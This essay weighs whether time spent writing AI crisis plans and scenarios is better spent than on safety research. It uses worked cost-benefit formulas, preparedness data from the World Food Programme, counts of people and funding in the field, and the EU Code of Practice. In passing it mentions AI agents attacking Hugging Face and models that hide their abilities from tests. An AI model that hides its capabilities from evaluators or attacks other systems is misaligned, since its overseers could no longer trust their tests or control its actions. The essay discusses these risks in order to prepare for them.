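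People who call crisis planning cheap insurance argue that a few hours of work protect against a loss that could be as large as human extinction. On this view, planning is worthwhile even though the crisis may never come, just as a small yearly premium is worth paying even though most insured houses never burn down.

Some crisis plans take much more time than others. A one-page scenario might take an afternoon. Hobbhahn suggested a prize for the best short-timeline plan, with a panel of perhaps five experts who would each spend five to ten hours judging. Judging would take 25 to 50 hours in total, though the entrants would probably spend far more. *AI 2040* took a year. Planners may also have to update their work, as GO-Science did in June 2026 with its 2025 scenarios for 2030.

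An insured household receives the whole payout, but a useful scenario also helps everyone else who reads it, so no single organisation has much reason to pay for writing one. *Project proposal*, written for a team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, suggests that scenario analysis for AI safety may be a public good that too few people supply. If so, the field may have done too little planning even though each organisation has chosen sensibly for itself.

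The comparison with insurance is weakest on the payout. An insurer is bound by contract to pay, but a plan helps only if someone in the crisis has it, trusts it and acts on it. If each step has an even chance once the previous one has happened, people will use the plan one time in eight. A plan is more like a fire extinguisher, which can't replace anything after the fire and helps only if someone knows where it is and picks it up in time.

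*AI 2040* could fail at any of these steps. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects that most people who discuss the scenario won't read it and will reduce it to a few sentences, starting with the idea that AI development should slow down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reduced it to slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. That summary is reasonable for a news item, but no official could carry out the plan from it. In a forum thread about the AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader couldn't tell who it was for, because they thought most politicians would find it too strange. Another guessed that politicians' staff read it, and that its authors become more likely to be asked for advice.

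Another problem is that people may not find the scenario or the plan credible. Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found the scenario so implausible that he didn't know where to begin. Hobbhahn first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right, though he later decided that the problem was very hard and that this was the best plan available.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Plan A co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, report that he and his co-authors put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5 to 20%. The chance that the scenario causes such a deal must be lower, because the two governments might reach a similar deal without it.

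Even a small chance that a plan helps may justify writing it if the loss it could prevent is large. Ryan Greenblatt, another co-author, thinks much of the plan would be useful even if governments adopted only part of it or did it badly. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only during a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what comes next. If Friedman is right, the authors don't have to persuade many people now, as long as someone remembers the plan when officials start looking for one.

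A playbook that a company writes for its own use is more likely to help in a crisis. The people who write it may be the ones who later need it, and they already know where it is and why they chose each step. But it usually protects against a much smaller loss, because it covers one company's response to a few kinds of incident. People who call planning "cheap insurance" often combine the small effort of writing a company playbook with the enormous loss that the international plan addresses, and there may be no single plan that takes so little effort and protects against so large a loss.

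### Thinking that lasts

Planners also reply that a plan can be useful even if nobody opens it again. Some quote Dwight Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything. People who have already argued about when to shut down an AI system will understand the choice better when they face it, even if the details are different.

The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument about the work companies do to satisfy the EU. It expects the EU to lose most of its influence over AI companies near crunch time, when they may care little about fines and release fewer of their best models in Europe. But the companies would have no reason to throw away the risk analyses they had written, and they might rely more on their safety teams as they grew more afraid of their own models. If the US government urgently asked how they secured and controlled those models, they could hand over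 existing documents. This forecast is plausible, since keeping a document costs a company almost nothing, though keeping a safety team costs more.

The lessons of planning mostly stay with the people who did it. If a company hires consultants to write its playbook, the consultants learn the most, and they probably won't be there during the crisis. The company also loses some of the benefit if the staff who wrote the playbook leave. Anyone who values planning for what it teaches should therefore want the executives and engineers who will face the decisions to take part. Their time is expensive, which somewhat weakens the claim that planning is cheap insurance.

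### When a plan makes people too confident

People who have a plan may become too sure of it. The AI Futures Project warns that someone who writes a detailed scenario can grow more confident while still being confused about the parts they skipped. Psychologists call a related mistake the simulation heuristic: people judge an event to be more likely because they can easily imagine it. Someone who has spent a year imagining one future in detail is especially likely to make this mistake. In a real crisis, a team that expects one kind of failure might lose days trying to fit the evidence to its plan, and do worse than a team without one.

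The group's remedies are to ask outsiders to review a scenario, to write several with different starting points, and to prefer policies that would work in many of them. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a post about the approach taken at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, argues that people should test each strategy against several plausible futures because neither AI experts nor forecasters can reliably predict what AI will do. This is a good answer to sceptics who dismiss planning because nobody can predict the crisis. But a team needs more time to write five scenarios than one, and it may still leave out what actually happens.

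The group also advises companies to revise their plans as they learn more about how AI is developing. This lets a company drop a mistaken assumption before it causes harm, but it also lets the company drop a rule because following it has become expensive. A plan written behind the veil of ignorance is much less fair if the company can rewrite it as soon as it learns which rules benefit it.

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 shows one way to build revision into a plan. The company defined a first set of thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promised to define each later set, with matching precautions, before a model crossed the previous one. This let Anthropic postpone details it could not yet foresee, but keeping the promises was voluntary.

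To reduce the difficulty, a company could let its engineers replace an outdated test whenever they had a better one, but require the safety officer's agreement, a review by outside experts and a published explanation for any change that allowed more risk. The company would have to adopt this rule early too, because at crunch time the executives it restrains would be deciding whether to adopt it.

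## How to estimate what a planning hour is worth

A simple formula makes it easier to see which amounts planners and sceptics disagree about. The formula below is an illustration devised for this comparison, not a published result, and the example inputs are invented.

Value of a plan = chance that a crunch of the planned kind comes × chance that people use the plan × crunch hours saved × exchange rate

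A crunch hour is an hour of work during crunch time. The exchange rate is the number of present hours worth giving up to save one crunch hour, so the estimate is in present hours. A researcher can compare it with what she would achieve by spending the planning time on an experiment instead.

Measuring everything in hours removes the size of the stakes from the comparison. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, did the same when comparing safety work aimed at AI that arrives soon with work aimed at AI that arrives later. He multiplied the chance that each problem arises by the chance that a little extra work solves it. He didn't have to estimate how bad a catastrophe would be, because both kinds of work would prevent the same one. Likewise, if the stakes were ten times higher, an hour of planning and an hour of research would both be worth ten times more, so the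 severity of human extinction isn't a reason to choose planning over research.

### How many present hours a crunch hour is worth

Trading hours at unequal rates also applies to ordinary life. In *Time-Time Tradeoffs*, Akash imagines someone who is twice as productive between noon and one o'clock as at other times. She should be willing to give up 90 minutes of ordinary time to free that hour, and would break even at 120 minutes. Akash judged an hour of community-building at a conference to be worth at least three hours of it at other times, and so planned to do more chores before or after conferences, even if they took longer.

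Researchers who would spend months now to save days in crunch time accept a much higher exchange rate. A working month is about 160 hours and a working day is 8, so spending a month to save a day means giving 20 hours now for each hour saved later. Some of them would spend months to save hours, and a month for an hour is a rate of 160. The person who wrote down this view remembered hearing it from researchers who work on controlling untrusted AI systems, and wasn't sure they would accept the rest of the argument.

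A rate of 20 is easier to judge when applied to more hours. At that rate, 200 crunch hours are worth 4,000 present hours, which is more than two years of one person's full-time work. Anyone who uses 20 should therefore be willing to spend two years on a plan certain to save 25 colleagues one day each during crunch time. Some people would accept that trade, and others will realise that 20 is too high for them.

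In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord guesses that early research on a specific risk may be worth less than a tenth as much as later research. This implies a rate above 10, but only for work done decades too early.

The rate could even be below 1. Some people who modelled the cost-effectiveness of field-building programmes assumed that research loses 20% of its value for each year it is delayed, because early researchers can do more to shape a new topic while few people are working on it. On that assumption, an hour of research two years from now is worth 0.64 of an hour today. They acknowledged that others think research gains value with delay, because better AI models will be available to study later. Someone who thinks research loses 20% a year would want about six research years in eight years' time in exchange for one today, while someone who thinks it gains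 20% a year would accept less than a quarter of a year.

A planner could accept the 20% loss for ordinary years and still think that an hour during a crisis is worth far more. The rate also depends on what the hour is for. *Slowing AI* lists technical research, government action and field-building among the good uses of extra time. A technical researcher may achieve much more in an hour once she can study the dangerous model, while a recruiter may achieve less, since someone who joins the field a month before the crisis ends has little time to help.

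### A hundred hours of planning or research

Take an alignment researcher with 100 hours to spend. She can write a plan for an AI emergency at her company. She thinks there is a 50% chance that a crunch of the kind she is planning for will come, and a 10% chance that her colleagues will use the plan if it does. If they use it, it will save them 200 crunch hours. With an exchange rate of 20, the plan is worth

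0.5 × 0.1 × 200 × 20 = 200 present hours.

Alternatively, she can spend the 100 hours on research. The results are worth 100 present hours whatever happens later. If a crunch comes, her software and the rough lessons from her experiments will also save 5 crunch hours, a figure that already allows for the chance that nobody uses them. The research is worth

100 + 0.5 × 5 × 20 = 150 present hours.

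So she should write the plan, but it comes out only slightly better than doing safety work now. The table shows how far each input could fall, with the others unchanged, before the two options would be equally good.

| Input | Value in the example | Value at which planning and research tie |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crunch of the planned kind | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that people use the plan | 10% | 7.5% |
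| Crunch hours the plan saves | 200 | 150 |
| Exchange rate | 20 | 13.3 |

Most people can't tell a 10% chance from a 7.5% chance by introspection. If the researcher has only her own impressions to go on, she can't be confident that the plan is the better choice.

The example also favours planning because it uses 50% for both options, even though her research could help in many kinds of crunch and the plan helps only in the kind it covers. If the 50% is the chance of any crunch, and only three in five crunches would be the kind she planned for, the plan is worth 120 hours while the research is still worth 150.

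Plans also go out of date. Suppose the plan loses half its value each year because staff leave, models change and new laws take effect. Its value will fall from 200 present hours to just under 150 after five months, and to 50 after two years. If the crunch comes in two years, the plan will be worth far less than the research.

She could keep the plan up to date, but that takes time too. If she spends 20 hours a year on revisions for two years and the plan keeps its full value, she will have spent 140 hours to get 200, while 140 hours of research would have produced 210. If revisions took 10 hours a year, the plan would produce slightly more than research, 200 against 180.

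### Stopping after ten hours

The earliest hours of planning are worth the most, as with the five-day playbook, but these totals don't show that. With the example's other inputs, each crunch hour saved is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 = 1 present hour. If the first 10 hours of planning save 80 of the 200 crunch hours, they are worth an average of 8 present hours each.

The other 90 hours of planning save the remaining 120 crunch hours, and return 1.33 each on average, while research returns 1.5 per hour. She does better to plan for 10 hours and then do research for 90 than to spend all her time on either. This split gives 80 + 135 = 215 present hours.

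She may do better still by stopping somewhat later than 10 hours, because some of the next 90 hours are worth more than others. Cotton-Barratt argues that when people have little idea how hard a problem is, the benefit of an extra hour tends to be inversely proportional to the work already done, so the hundredth hour achieves about a tenth of what the tenth did. He was writing about safety problems, but the same pattern is a reasonable first guess for planning. If the returns to planning fall this way after the first 10 hours, she should stop after about 35.

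| Hours of planning | Hours of research | Value of the plan | Value of the research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 10 | 90 | 80 | 135 | 215 |
| 35 | 65 | 145 | 98 | 243 |
| 100 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

A short plan is also worthwhile under some assumptions that make a long one a mistake. If the plan loses three-quarters of its value before the crunch, the first 10 hours are still worth 2 present hours each. They beat research as long as the chance of use is above about 2%, compared with 7.5% for the full plan, and the exchange rate is above about 2.7. If a crunch hour is worth no more than a present hour, even the short plan is not worthwhile, however likely a crunch is.

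This assumes that nobody has already done the first 10 hours. If a company has adopted a good published template for incidents, such as the US agencies' ten practices, and decided who will carry out each part, its next planner starts at hour 11. A field may also need fewer new plans if every organisation in it already writes its own first draft.

### Which numbers planners and sceptics would choose

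A sceptic can start with the chance of a crunch. Ruthenis argues that current AI systems need much more data than people do to learn a skill, and generalise badly from that data. He doubts these methods would produce an AI able to kill everyone, even if developers used them to build a self-improving system. Someone persuaded by this might put the chance of a crunch during a plan's useful life at 10%, which makes the full plan worth 40 hours and the research 110. Planners who expect the rushed decisions described on the AI Futures blog might put it at 90%, which makes the plan worth 360 hours and the research 190.

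The two sides also disagree about how likely people are to use a plan. If they use it one time in eight, as assumed earlier, the 100-hour plan is worth 250 present hours. A sceptic might give each of the three steps (having the plan, trusting it and acting on it) a one-in-three chance. People would then use the plan one time in 27, and it would be worth 74 present hours. A planner would expect executives to use a playbook they wrote themselves more often than one time in eight.

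Some evidence on how much time preparation saves comes from outside AI. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN agency that delivers food in emergencies, examined 19 of its own preparations. WFP's *Updated Return on Investment for Preparedness to Respond study* (2026) estimates that they let the agency respond 25 days sooner on average and saved $3.40 in response costs for every dollar spent. Two earlier rounds of research, described in the full report (Meyer, Calo and Sen, 2026), found average savings of 10 and 14 days.

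These figures suggest that preparation can save weeks, but the largest savings came from measures with no close equivalent in a playbook. WFP saved 65 days by storing food near places where disasters were likely, and 100 days by buying and positioning food through a central system. The closest match for a tabletop exercise and a list of people to call is WFP's category of simulations, rosters and staff available at short notice, which can make a response up to 14 days faster. WFP did not calculate how much money that category saves, but it estimates that its core emergency training returns about $10 for every dollar spent.

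These estimates don't come from experiments. In one case study, WFP compared the actual cost of running a logistics base with an estimate of what emergencies would have cost without it. The base saved 7 to 14 days per use but returned only $1.20 for each dollar spent. Meyer and colleagues also cite a separate UN review in which early action before disasters returned between 46 cents and $7.10 per dollar, so some of it cost more than it saved. WFP's own staff supplied most of the data for its 2026 study, and the agency uses such studies to show donors why preparation deserves funding.

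WFP also expects to face emergencies every year, whereas an AI company may never face the crunch it planned for. An earlier report, WFP (2017), found that a dollar of preparation saved more than two dollars "in the event of the next emergency occurrence". The example assumes nearly the same return, with 100 hours of planning saving 200 crunch hours if people use the plan. But there is only a 5% chance that a crunch comes and people use the plan, so the expected saving is 10 crunch hours. The plan beats research only because each of those hours counts as 20. WFP's figures can't justify that weighting, because the agency values a dollar saved in an emergency about the same as any other dollar.

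Both sides can also question the value of research. *You should delay engineering-heavy research* describes its author's contribution to one paper, about ten pages of mathematics and algorithmic work, and guesses that a follow-up in 2025 would have taken only days if OpenAI's o3 model was as good as promised. If AI will soon do most of a project, finishing it by hand now gains little. If the results of the researcher's 100 hours are worth only 20 present hours, the total for research falls from 150 to 70, and the plan needs only a 3.5% chance of use to match it. But *You should delay engineering-heavy research* also considers a survey of open problems in AI safety well timed, so the low value given to engineering may not apply to other research.

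On the opposite view, research is worth much more than planning. In what *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* calls the multiplicative model, people will mostly direct and judge the work of AIs doing research, and those who understand the subject better will get far more out of them. The post suggests that understanding built today could be worth ten times as much at crunch time. If that means 100 hours of research would be worth 1,000 present hours in a crunch, then a 50% chance of a crunch gives them an expected value of 500 hours, well above the plan's 200. The post offers no measurement to support the tenfold figure and calls its models highly simplified. One reader doubted that human supervision would limit progress for long, and expected more benefit from tools that let a company use stronger models safely. Some of the multiplier could also apply to planning,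 because people learn from rehearsing a crisis.

Researchers' estimates of saved time can change quickly. One researcher judged that better tools alone could make a project three to five times faster. After the project moved from toy models to real ones, experiments took longer and results were harder to interpret. The researcher then expected 6 to 12 months of work on tools to make the project only 1.5 to 2 times faster. The 5 crunch hours credited to research in the example could be wrong by at least as much.

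The value of a planning hour also depends on the subject of the plan. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends preparing now for problems that will arise before superintelligence can help with them, such as the risk of an AI takeover, and for problems that people can solve only before it arrives, such as setting rules for the use of space. It argues that there is limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, which will probably come later, though it still suggests that a few people develop expertise. If a future AI can write an equally good plan in an afternoon, and there will be time for it to do so, writing the plan now saves almost nothing.

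### What the formula leaves out

A plan can do harm if people follow it when it doesn't fit. Suppose it would save 200 crunch hours when it is right but waste 300 when it is wrong. With a 20% chance of being wrong, its average saving falls from 200 hours to 100, and the plan is worth 100 present hours instead of 200. The plan and research are worth the same when the chance of being wrong is 10%. The researcher should subtract similar losses from the value of her experiments.

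The formula counts time saved, but a plan may be worth having because it leads to a better decision, even if that decision takes just as long. WFP faced the same problem in its study, so besides time and money, it rated its preparations from 1 to 3 for their effects on people's well-being, the economy and society. Those ratings are useful, but a score such as 2.3 for well-being can't be added to a time saving such as 25 days.

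To include the value of a better decision, the team can estimate how many crunch hours it would give up to get one. If a plan that gets used has a 2% chance of stopping a company from deploying a dangerous model, and the team would give up 10,000 crunch hours to stop it, the plan gains another 200 crunch hours. This doubles its value to 400 present hours. But the 10,000 figure is even harder to check than the exchange rate, and using it brings back the argument about stakes, because a planner who thinks the decision matters enough can make almost any plan look worthwhile.

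Some of the benefit of planning comes before any crisis. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, which sets out a strategy for an imagined AI developer called Magma, was written partly to help its author and readers decide how to use their time. Hours saved this way count in full, with no discount for the chance that a crisis never comes.

The chance that a plan is used may also be correlated with the exchange rate. Multiplying the averages gives the right answer only if people are as likely to use the plan in a fast crisis as in a slow one. But hours are most valuable when there are fewest of them, and that may be when nobody has time to open a document. Suppose a slow crisis and a fast one are equally likely. In the slow one, the exchange rate is 5 and the chance of use is 18%. In the fast one, the rate is 35 and the chance is 2%. The averages are still 20 and 10%, as in the original example,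 but the plan is worth 80 present hours instead of 200. If the two chances were swapped, it would be worth 320. A plan is therefore worth more if people can follow it in the first ten minutes of an emergency.

A plan's value also depends on whose hours it saves. In one model of field-building programmes, the time of students, engineers and senior researchers had different weights, and the time of politicians, lobbyists and military leaders counted as nothing. That zero weight was reasonable for programmes that produce research, but it would be a mistake for a playbook that saves an official's time. Someone comparing such a playbook with an experiment has to decide how many research hours an hour of a minister's attention is worth.

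A plan's value can also depend on how other organisations respond to it. If one company publishes a good playbook, it is worth more if rivals copy it and less if they neglect their own planning as a result. A critic of a similar model for AI safety spending pointed out that it works well for someone who controls the whole budget. Anyone who controls only part of it has to treat the problem as a game against other funders and AI companies, and the mathematics soon becomes unmanageable.

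Even without these complications, small errors in the inputs multiply. If the researcher has overestimated each of the four inputs by a quarter, and the true values are 40%, 8%, 160 and 16, the plan is worth 82 present hours and the research 132. If the true values are each a fifth higher than she thought, the plan is worth 415 and the research 172. The estimate of 200 present hours is therefore much less precise than it looks, and even a range from 80 to 400 would be optimistic about how well anyone can guess the inputs.

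Cotton-Barratt had the same difficulty with his model. He collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre in Oxford. With the middle estimates, extra work on AI arriving within 20 years was about three times as valuable as extra work on AI arriving later. When he assumed that work done now makes the field grow, work on later AI was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on earlier AI. In the first version, work on earlier AI is about an eighth as valuable as work on later AI with everyone's lowest estimates, and about 150 times as valuable with everyone's highest.

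He warned that explicit models can be "brittle" and suggested also asking whether people are likely to do too much or too little of something by default. He suspected that people avoid work that will probably seem wasted afterwards, because they dislike looking foolish. Crisis planning could be that kind of work. In the worked example, the plan goes unused 95% of the time, so a researcher who spent 100 hours writing it will usually have nothing to show for them. A manager who judges her by visible results may therefore discourage planning even when it is the better choice. But people could also plan too much, because some planners enjoy inventing dramatic futures and a vivid scenario can attract more attention than a careful experiment.

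## Whether planning takes hours away from research

In the worked example, the researcher took all 100 hours of planning from her research and lost experiments worth 150 present hours. But she wrote the plan alone, and a company could give most of the writing to staff who would not have been running experiments. If a researcher contributed only 25 of the 100 hours, research would lose about 38 present hours, and the plan would need only a 2% chance of use to make up for that, instead of 7.5%. A fair comparison would also subtract the value of what the other writers would have done with their 75 hours.

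### How many people plan for crunch time

Nobody has counted the hours that planning takes away from research. The closest substitute is McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which sorts organisations into categories such as interpretability, governance and advocacy, but has no category for planning. It lists the AI Futures Project, with five people, under advocacy.

Those five are about 0.5% of his total of 1,100. A more generous count would add everyone at five other organisations that do some work on scenarios, foresight or preparedness: The Future Society (18), Forethought (8), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (5), the Transformative Futures Institute (4) and AI Impacts (3). That makes 43 people, or 4%. This overcounts the planners at these organisations, because much of their work is on other things, but it leaves out planners inside AI companies and governments. If those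 add up to another 20 full-time workers, which is a guess, the share is still below 6%. Sorting the organisations differently would give a different range.

The total is also uncertain. One reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* objected that it counts people at AI safety organisations and so misses academics who do safety research under another name. Another reader, who works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, guessed that only about a quarter of the centre's work was relevant, although McAleese had counted 25 people there.

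Estimates for AI companies differ even more. McAleese lists 105 safety workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including those in governance. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted roughly 373 among more than 11,000 staff at those three companies and xAI, according to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where McAleese had listed 25. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of safety work, though the companies may also have hired in the six months between the two counts. Using Olson's figure instead of McAleese's would bring the field to nearly 1,400 people and make planners a slightly smaller share of it.

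Planning also receives a small share of the money. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers 13 funders, whose donations total about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because these funders also give to each other. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, with $409 million in 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) uses a different definition and reports $351 million for 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026.

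By September 2025 the AI Futures Project (2025) had received $4.49 million in new grants and donations, most of what it needed to continue through 2026. That is less than 1% of the donations on Manifund's list for 2025. Coefficient Giving has since approved $160 million, about 36 times as much, for a single new organisation doing alignment research. But planning also happens inside organisations with other purposes, including Coefficient Giving, which launched a team in 2025 to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years.

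With shares this small, planning can't have taken much from research so far. If all 63 people in the generous count became alignment researchers, McAleese's 600 technical workers would increase by about a tenth. If only the five at the AI Futures Project did, the increase would be less than 1%. Money is even less of a constraint, at least for Coefficient Giving, which says its main limit is staff time. But a few of the 63 may be badly needed in research, so it matters who does the planning.

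### What contests, exercises and scenarios cost

In *Contest for Better AGI Safety Plans*, Peter Gebauer, a research manager at ERA in Cambridge, proposed prizes to get other people to write plans that would work if AGI arrived within two to four years without a major safety breakthrough first. Entrants could submit a whole plan, part of one, or improvements to an existing one. He estimated that the smallest version of the contest would cost about $50,000 to $75,000 and the largest about $250,000.

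Gebauer expected to spend 390 hours organising it, at 15 hours a week for 26 weeks. For the first round of review, he assumed 100 submissions, with three reviewers spending 30 minutes on each. At $50 an hour, those 150 hours would cost $7,500, and he allowed up to $10,000. In the larger versions, three to five judges would also read each submission for 45 minutes. He put the cost of this at $18,000 to $25,000, although his assumptions give $11,250 to $18,750.

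The judges would be respected senior people, and $50 an hour may be far less than their time is worth to the field. Gebauer listed wasting their time as a risk and proposed screening out weak submissions before the judges saw them.

The budget leaves out the time people spend writing submissions, which is worth more than any item it includes. If 100 entrants spent 20 hours each (an invented figure), they would spend 2,000 hours, 13 times as many as the first-round reviewers. At $50 an hour, that time would be worth $100,000, more than the whole minimum budget, and only 13 entrants would win a prize. Gebauer wanted experts in AI safety, governance and strategy to enter, and the more of them who did, the more time the contest would take from direct work.

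Those hours might still be well spent. Gebauer pointed to an earlier contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. Its organisers paid $275,000 and received counterarguments they had missed in hundreds of hours of their own thinking. The entrants were working on a technical research problem, though, so the contest's success supports holding contests more than it supports making plans.

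It is unclear whether anyone funded Gebauer's contest. His page on Manifund, a platform where people post projects and donors choose which to fund, shows no donation or decision.

The AI Futures Project runs a tabletop exercise in which 8 to 14 people spend about four hours playing parts such as the US president or the head of the leading AI company. Each session therefore takes 32 to 56 hours of players' time. The group had run about 35 sessions by 2025, which took between 1,120 and 1,960 hours in total, or at most about one person's working year. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, noted that each session also needs an expert to run it in person. The AI Futures Project was considering an online version and a board game, which would reduce that need.

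Two players told the group that the exercise had caused them to change their career path. The group does not say what they changed to, but if both moved into safety work as a result, they would need well under a year to make up the hours that all the players spent on the exercise.

A big scenario takes far more time. In 2025 the AI Futures Project asked for at least $1.9 million to keep its existing team working until the end of 2026. That suggests a year of the team's time costs more than $1 million, so its year on *AI 2040* probably cost about that much.

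| Planning work | Hours | Whose hours |
|---|---|---|
| First draft of a company playbook (from the worked example) | 10 | Staff |
| One RAND exercise | 20–32 | Players |
| One AI Futures Project exercise | 32–56 | Players |
| First review of 100 contest submissions | 150 | Reviewers |
| Organising the contest | 390 | Organiser |
| Writing 100 submissions, at 20 hours each | 2,000 | Entrants |
| *AI 2040*, if five people spent a full year on it | 9,000 | Scenario writers |

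The table leaves out the time RAND's researchers and the AI Futures Project's staff spent designing their exercises, which they can reuse in many sessions.

### An executive, a researcher, a strategist and an official

A chief executive would otherwise spend her time on products, investors or hiring, so an hour she spends on a crisis plan takes almost nothing directly from research. Her staff can draft nearly all of the plan, but only she and the board can decide who may halt a deployment. A plan that takes ten hours to write might therefore need one hour from her. She should still compare planning with the best thing she could do for safety in that hour. If she could use the hour to approve ten more safety researchers, the plan should wait until the next day.

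The safety researcher inside the company gives up the most by planning. She would otherwise test models or build monitors, often on systems that few outsiders can study, and by Olson's count only about one in 30 of her colleagues also works on safety. Many of the company's other employees, including security engineers who respond to ordinary break-ins and lawyers who know what it must report, could write most of a playbook without her. They need her for what she alone knows, such as which test results would suggest that a model is hiding its abilities, and she could probably explain that in an afternoon. The worked example has her write the whole plan, which takes more away from safety research than almost any other way of getting one.

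Strategists outside the companies could otherwise do governance research, make grants or start organisations. *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving's call for people to found AI safety organisations, describes top talent as the bottleneck to progress. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, claims that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Spread across 1,800 working hours, that is about $17,000 an hour. A grantmaker adds much less value than that, because a colleague might have made many of the same grants. But even if the new grantmaker's judgement made the money only 5% more useful, an hour of their work would be worth more than $800, compared with the $50 that Gebauer would pay a reviewer.

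Most strategists couldn't get a job in AI safety research, so if they weren't writing a crisis scenario, they might be writing another policy paper. They can write about relations between governments or between companies as well as almost anyone, but they would struggle to write a company's playbook because they don't know who controls its systems.

What an official gives up to plan depends on her job. Some officials already have too much safety work. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times story, reports that several staff at the UK's AI Security Institute had gone on sick leave because of stress. It links low morale and burnout there partly to an intense schedule of testing unreleased models. If one of these officials spends an hour planning, she may lose an hour of testing a model before its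 release, or an hour of sleep.

A civil servant who handles floods or power cuts gives up no AI safety work when she spends four hours in an AI crisis exercise, though her department loses those hours. Consultants could draft a government plan, but only officials can decide which department will act and get the others to agree.

### Is planning a separate skill?

Gebauer argued that planning is a distinct skill, and that people with good technical judgement don't necessarily have good strategic judgement. If he is right, planning takes little away from research, because the best planners would not have been among the best researchers.

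The AI Futures Project's staff list partly supports him. In 2025 the team's specialities included forecasting, AI policy and AI chip production. Its director had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, and another member ranked first on a RAND forecasting leaderboard. Nobody on the list is described as running alignment experiments. If the group closed, its staff would probably add little to alignment research, though several good people might move into governance research.

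Gebauer's own examples of useful plans suggest that planning does take hours away from research. They include a checklist by Sam Bowman, who led an alignment research group at New York University, the short-timeline plan by Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, and a technical paper from Google that Gebauer calls the most thorough plan for alignment. Researchers wrote these because a plan for aligning an AI system has to identify which techniques might work.

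Ryan Greenblatt is an even clearer case. He is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted AI systems. He co-wrote *AI 2040* and helped investigate how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. He could have spent that time on research, although he may have learned things from both projects that improved his research.

Planning probably needs researchers for only some tasks, such as judging which safeguards would work. Other people can forecast, draft, run exercises and persuade officials. Two donors to the AI Futures Project made suggestions that fit this division in comments on a funding page. Chen thought the team already had plenty of researchers and might gain much more from someone who could write for a wide audience. Neel Nanda wanted it to hire someone with substantial policy or lobbying experience. Nobody seems to have tested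 the idea by giving researchers and professional planners the same task.

Junior researchers might also write plans without taking much time away from research. Fellowship programmes will probably produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field, and employers are short of senior staff to supervise them. A graduate without a research job gives up little research by drafting a scenario. But somebody experienced has to check the draft, which still takes some time from the people who are hardest to replace.

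Even organising can take up scarce time. Gebauer manages researchers, a role that employers in the field find especially hard to fill. He described the contest as independent of his job, so he may have meant to run it in his spare time.

### Planning that EU rules already require

Some companies must now do part of this planning whether or not they think it worthwhile. The EU's Code of Practice explains how to comply with the AI Act, its 2024 law on AI. A company can legally ignore the code, but must then convince regulators that it obeys the Act in some other way. The code's strictest chapter normally covers developers that train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations, unless they can show that the model is well behind the most advanced ones.

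According to the AI Futures Project, these companies must consider four risks: loss of control of an AI system, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must write detailed scenarios for each risk and model it formally, which no company was publicly known to have done before. They must also write a framework explaining how they will manage the risks, and forecast when their models will reach the next level of danger. They must name people responsible for severe risks and give them enough resources and some independence. Enforcement was due to begin in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of revenue.

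A researcher at one of these companies doesn't have to weigh the required hours against her experiments, because the company will spend them anyway. But she needs to know what her colleagues have already written. If they have done the equivalent of the first 10 hours of her plan, the returns assumed in the worked example make her next planning hour worth about 5 present hours, compared with 1.5 for an hour of research. If they have done the equivalent of 20 hours, her next planning hour is worth about 2.6. After 35 hours, research is the better use of her time.

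Compliance documents may cover less of the necessary planning than their length suggests. A scenario written for a regulator describes how a model could cause harm, but it doesn't have to include which engineer can cut off an agent's access on a Sunday night. A voluntary hour spent turning a required scenario into instructions, or rehearsing it, could be worth more than before the Code, because someone has already taken the time to describe the danger.

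The required work also leaves out some of the models that matter most at crunch time. Companies send the EU a report on a new model when they release it there. The AI Futures Project expects companies to keep more of their best models for internal use near crunch time. If they do, planning for those models may remain voluntary, however large their compliance departments become.

Compliance can take time from research if a company has its safety researchers write the reports, because they then run fewer experiments. If the company hires new people instead, the safety team grows and may be able to help with other work later. The AI Futures Project expects companies to build up competent safety teams to comply. It also doubts that regulators can easily tell from outside whether the people named as responsible are truly independent, so a company could satisfy the rules on paper without becoming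 much better prepared for the hours it spent.

One part of the Code could make voluntary planning more valuable. Companies must keep their frameworks and their methods for estimating risk at least "state-of-the-art", which the AI Futures Project takes to mean roughly as good as their rivals' or better. If one company develops a better way to plan, the EU could press the others to match it, so an hour of voluntary work might improve planning at several companies. But the rule would also make it harder for the first company to return to a weaker method later, and an executive who foresees this may prefer not to exceed the required standard.

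The Code places no such duties on government departments or most small developers, which is why many of them have not yet drafted a plan. If the first hours of planning are the most useful, a strategist choosing between a ministry with no plan and a company that has already complied should usually help the ministry, provided someone there has the authority to use the plan.

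## How well crunch time can be foreseen, and how soon it may come

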